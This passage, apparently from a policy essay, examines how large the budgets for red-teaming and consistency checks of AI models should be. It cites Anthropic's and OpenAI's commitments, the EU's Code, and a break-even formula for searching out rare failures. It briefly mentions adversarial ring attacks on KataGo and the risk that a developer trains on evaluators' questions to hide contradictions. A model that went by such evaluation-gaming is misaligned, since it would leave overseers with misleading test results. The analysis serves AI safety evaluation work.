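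The 1% figure was for drawing out hidden abilities, and Anthropic didn't derive it from a violation rate. It also grows only in proportion to training cost, so with a = 0.5 and b = 1 it would fall behind by a factor of two each time that cost quadruples. Anthropic removed the figure and the sixfold margin in October 2024, explaining that specific methods may become outdated. It replaced them with a requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. Published proposals to set budgets for general red-teaming or consistency checks as a share of training compute are hard to find.

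Under the EU's Code, evaluators should also match the ability of people who might misuse the model. This standard makes sense for safeguards, because a developer can estimate what a criminal group or a government might spend. It gives less guidance on contradictions, which occur in ordinary use without an adversary.

Two other standards in Anthropic's policies cover work done by people. The 2023 version expected world-class experts to spend "at least many dozens of hours" on each topic before the company released a model in its next risk category, whatever the model's size. The 2026 version includes a plan, for systems that could greatly speed up AI research, to make internal testers better at finding ways around safeguards than all the company's bug bounty participants combined. This standard is based on results, so the work needed to meet it would rise if outsiders improved. But the company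 could also meet it with little work if few outsiders took part.

### Shares of a research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Safety covers far more than testing, including research on building safer systems and understanding existing ones. If searches for violations received a twentieth of that third, they would get about 1.7% of the whole budget. Bengio and colleagues argued for the third as a matter of priorities and didn't derive it from the cost of finding failures.

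Whether a percentage pledge grows with a company's computing depends on its wording. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Because that was a share of a fixed amount, the pledge would amount to only 2% of the new total if OpenAI's computing grew tenfold. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge while the team existed.

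Newer commitments give outsiders more access to AI companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. Evaluators inside a company could at least see whether a promised testing budget reaches the people who do the testing.

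### Compute is a poor proxy

Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability because one has better data or a better method. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, which explains the Act's compute threshold, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had expected its duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced, and asked the European Commission to raise it or add measures of capability.

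Measuring capability wouldn't fully solve the problem. The two equally strong versions of Stockfish differed about threefold on most consistency checks, so a budget based on either compute or playing strength would have been wrong for at least one of them.

A developer can avoid much of this by measuring the violation rate first. If 20 of 1,000 random tests fail, the rate is about 2%, and finding 100 violations will take about 5,000 tests. If none fail, the rate is probably below 0.3%, and finding 100 will take at least 33,000. Anthropic's first policy allowed something similar, running harder tests only if easier ones gave warning signs. Contradictions require the opposite rule, because a model that passes the easy tests needs a larger search. Developers can still use training compute to decide when to measure again, because they know it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the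 model.

### Returns diminish

Böhme and Falk's work on fuzzing suggests that each further flaw can take twice as many machines to find as the last, so increasing the search budget will eventually yield very few new flaws. Whether finding one more flaw is worth the extra machines depends on how much people use the model and how much harm each failure does.

Suppose one kind of failure occurs at a rate p, each test costs q, people will use the model U times, and each failure does harm worth H. Finding the failure costs q/p on average. If a fix removes it completely, the fix avoids harm worth pUH. The search pays for itself when

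p > √(q / (UH)).

If a test costs 1 cent, the model is used a billion times and each failure does $1 of harm, it is worth looking for failures that occur more than about once in 316,000 uses. At that rate, the search costs about $3,160 and avoids about the same in harm. If each failure did $10,000 of harm instead, it would be worth looking for failures 100 times rarer.

The objection is right that a developer should stop searching at some point, but that point comes later as people rely on the model more. A hundredfold increase in use justifies looking for failures ten times rarer. The weakest assumption is that a fix works, since retraining KataGo often removed one ring attack but left it vulnerable to another. If a fix removes only a tenth of the harm, failures must be about three times as common to be worth searching for.

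### Access and skill matter more than volume

In the sphere experiment, no plausible budget for random tests could have matched reading the network's weights. Anthropic's review is a more ordinary example, since a test that leaves out step-by-step reasoning can underestimate a model no matter how many times it runs.

The EU's Code covers evaluators' access and skills in more detail than their computing resources. Where appropriate, evaluators should see the model's internal activations and chains of reasoning, and work with the version that has the fewest safeguards. They should have relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate in the field or three years of experience. The developer may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test questions without permission. This restriction matters for consistency checks because a developer that trained on the questions could remove the contradictions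 they expose while leaving others in place.

Better access makes each test more informative, which lowers K, but running many tests still reduces the chance of missing a violation. The objection is strongest against a rule that counts only compute, because a company could satisfy such a rule by running a weak automated search for a long time. A developer could guard against that by planting known faults and setting the search budget at the amount required to find most of them.

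### Rivals bear unequal costs

A company that tests heavily may release its models later than one that doesn't. Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite with a broader version of this argument, saying that if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

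The budget rule would also treat large and small developers differently. If a + b = 1.5, a developer with 100 times as much compute would have to use ten times as large a share of it for searching, for example 10% instead of 1%. This would slow the leader more than its followers, who could copy its methods and use its published checks. A minimum budget would burden small developers too, because a few hundred GPU-days is negligible for a large company but could equal most of a small project's training compute.

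An industry-wide requirement would answer part of the objection, since no company could gain by skipping the tests. Anthropic says third parties should decide which developers must make a case for safety, while trying to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. The EU's Code lets small companies comply in a simplified way and waives outside evaluation for a model no riskier than one already judged acceptable. That waiver suits dangerous abilities better than contradictions, because a model can score lower than an approved one on every ability test and still contradict itself more.

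The Code also encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. For consistency checks, sharing would save the human time spent writing rules and confirming that two questions are equivalent, since that work is the same for every model. Each developer would still pay to run its own model on the checks.
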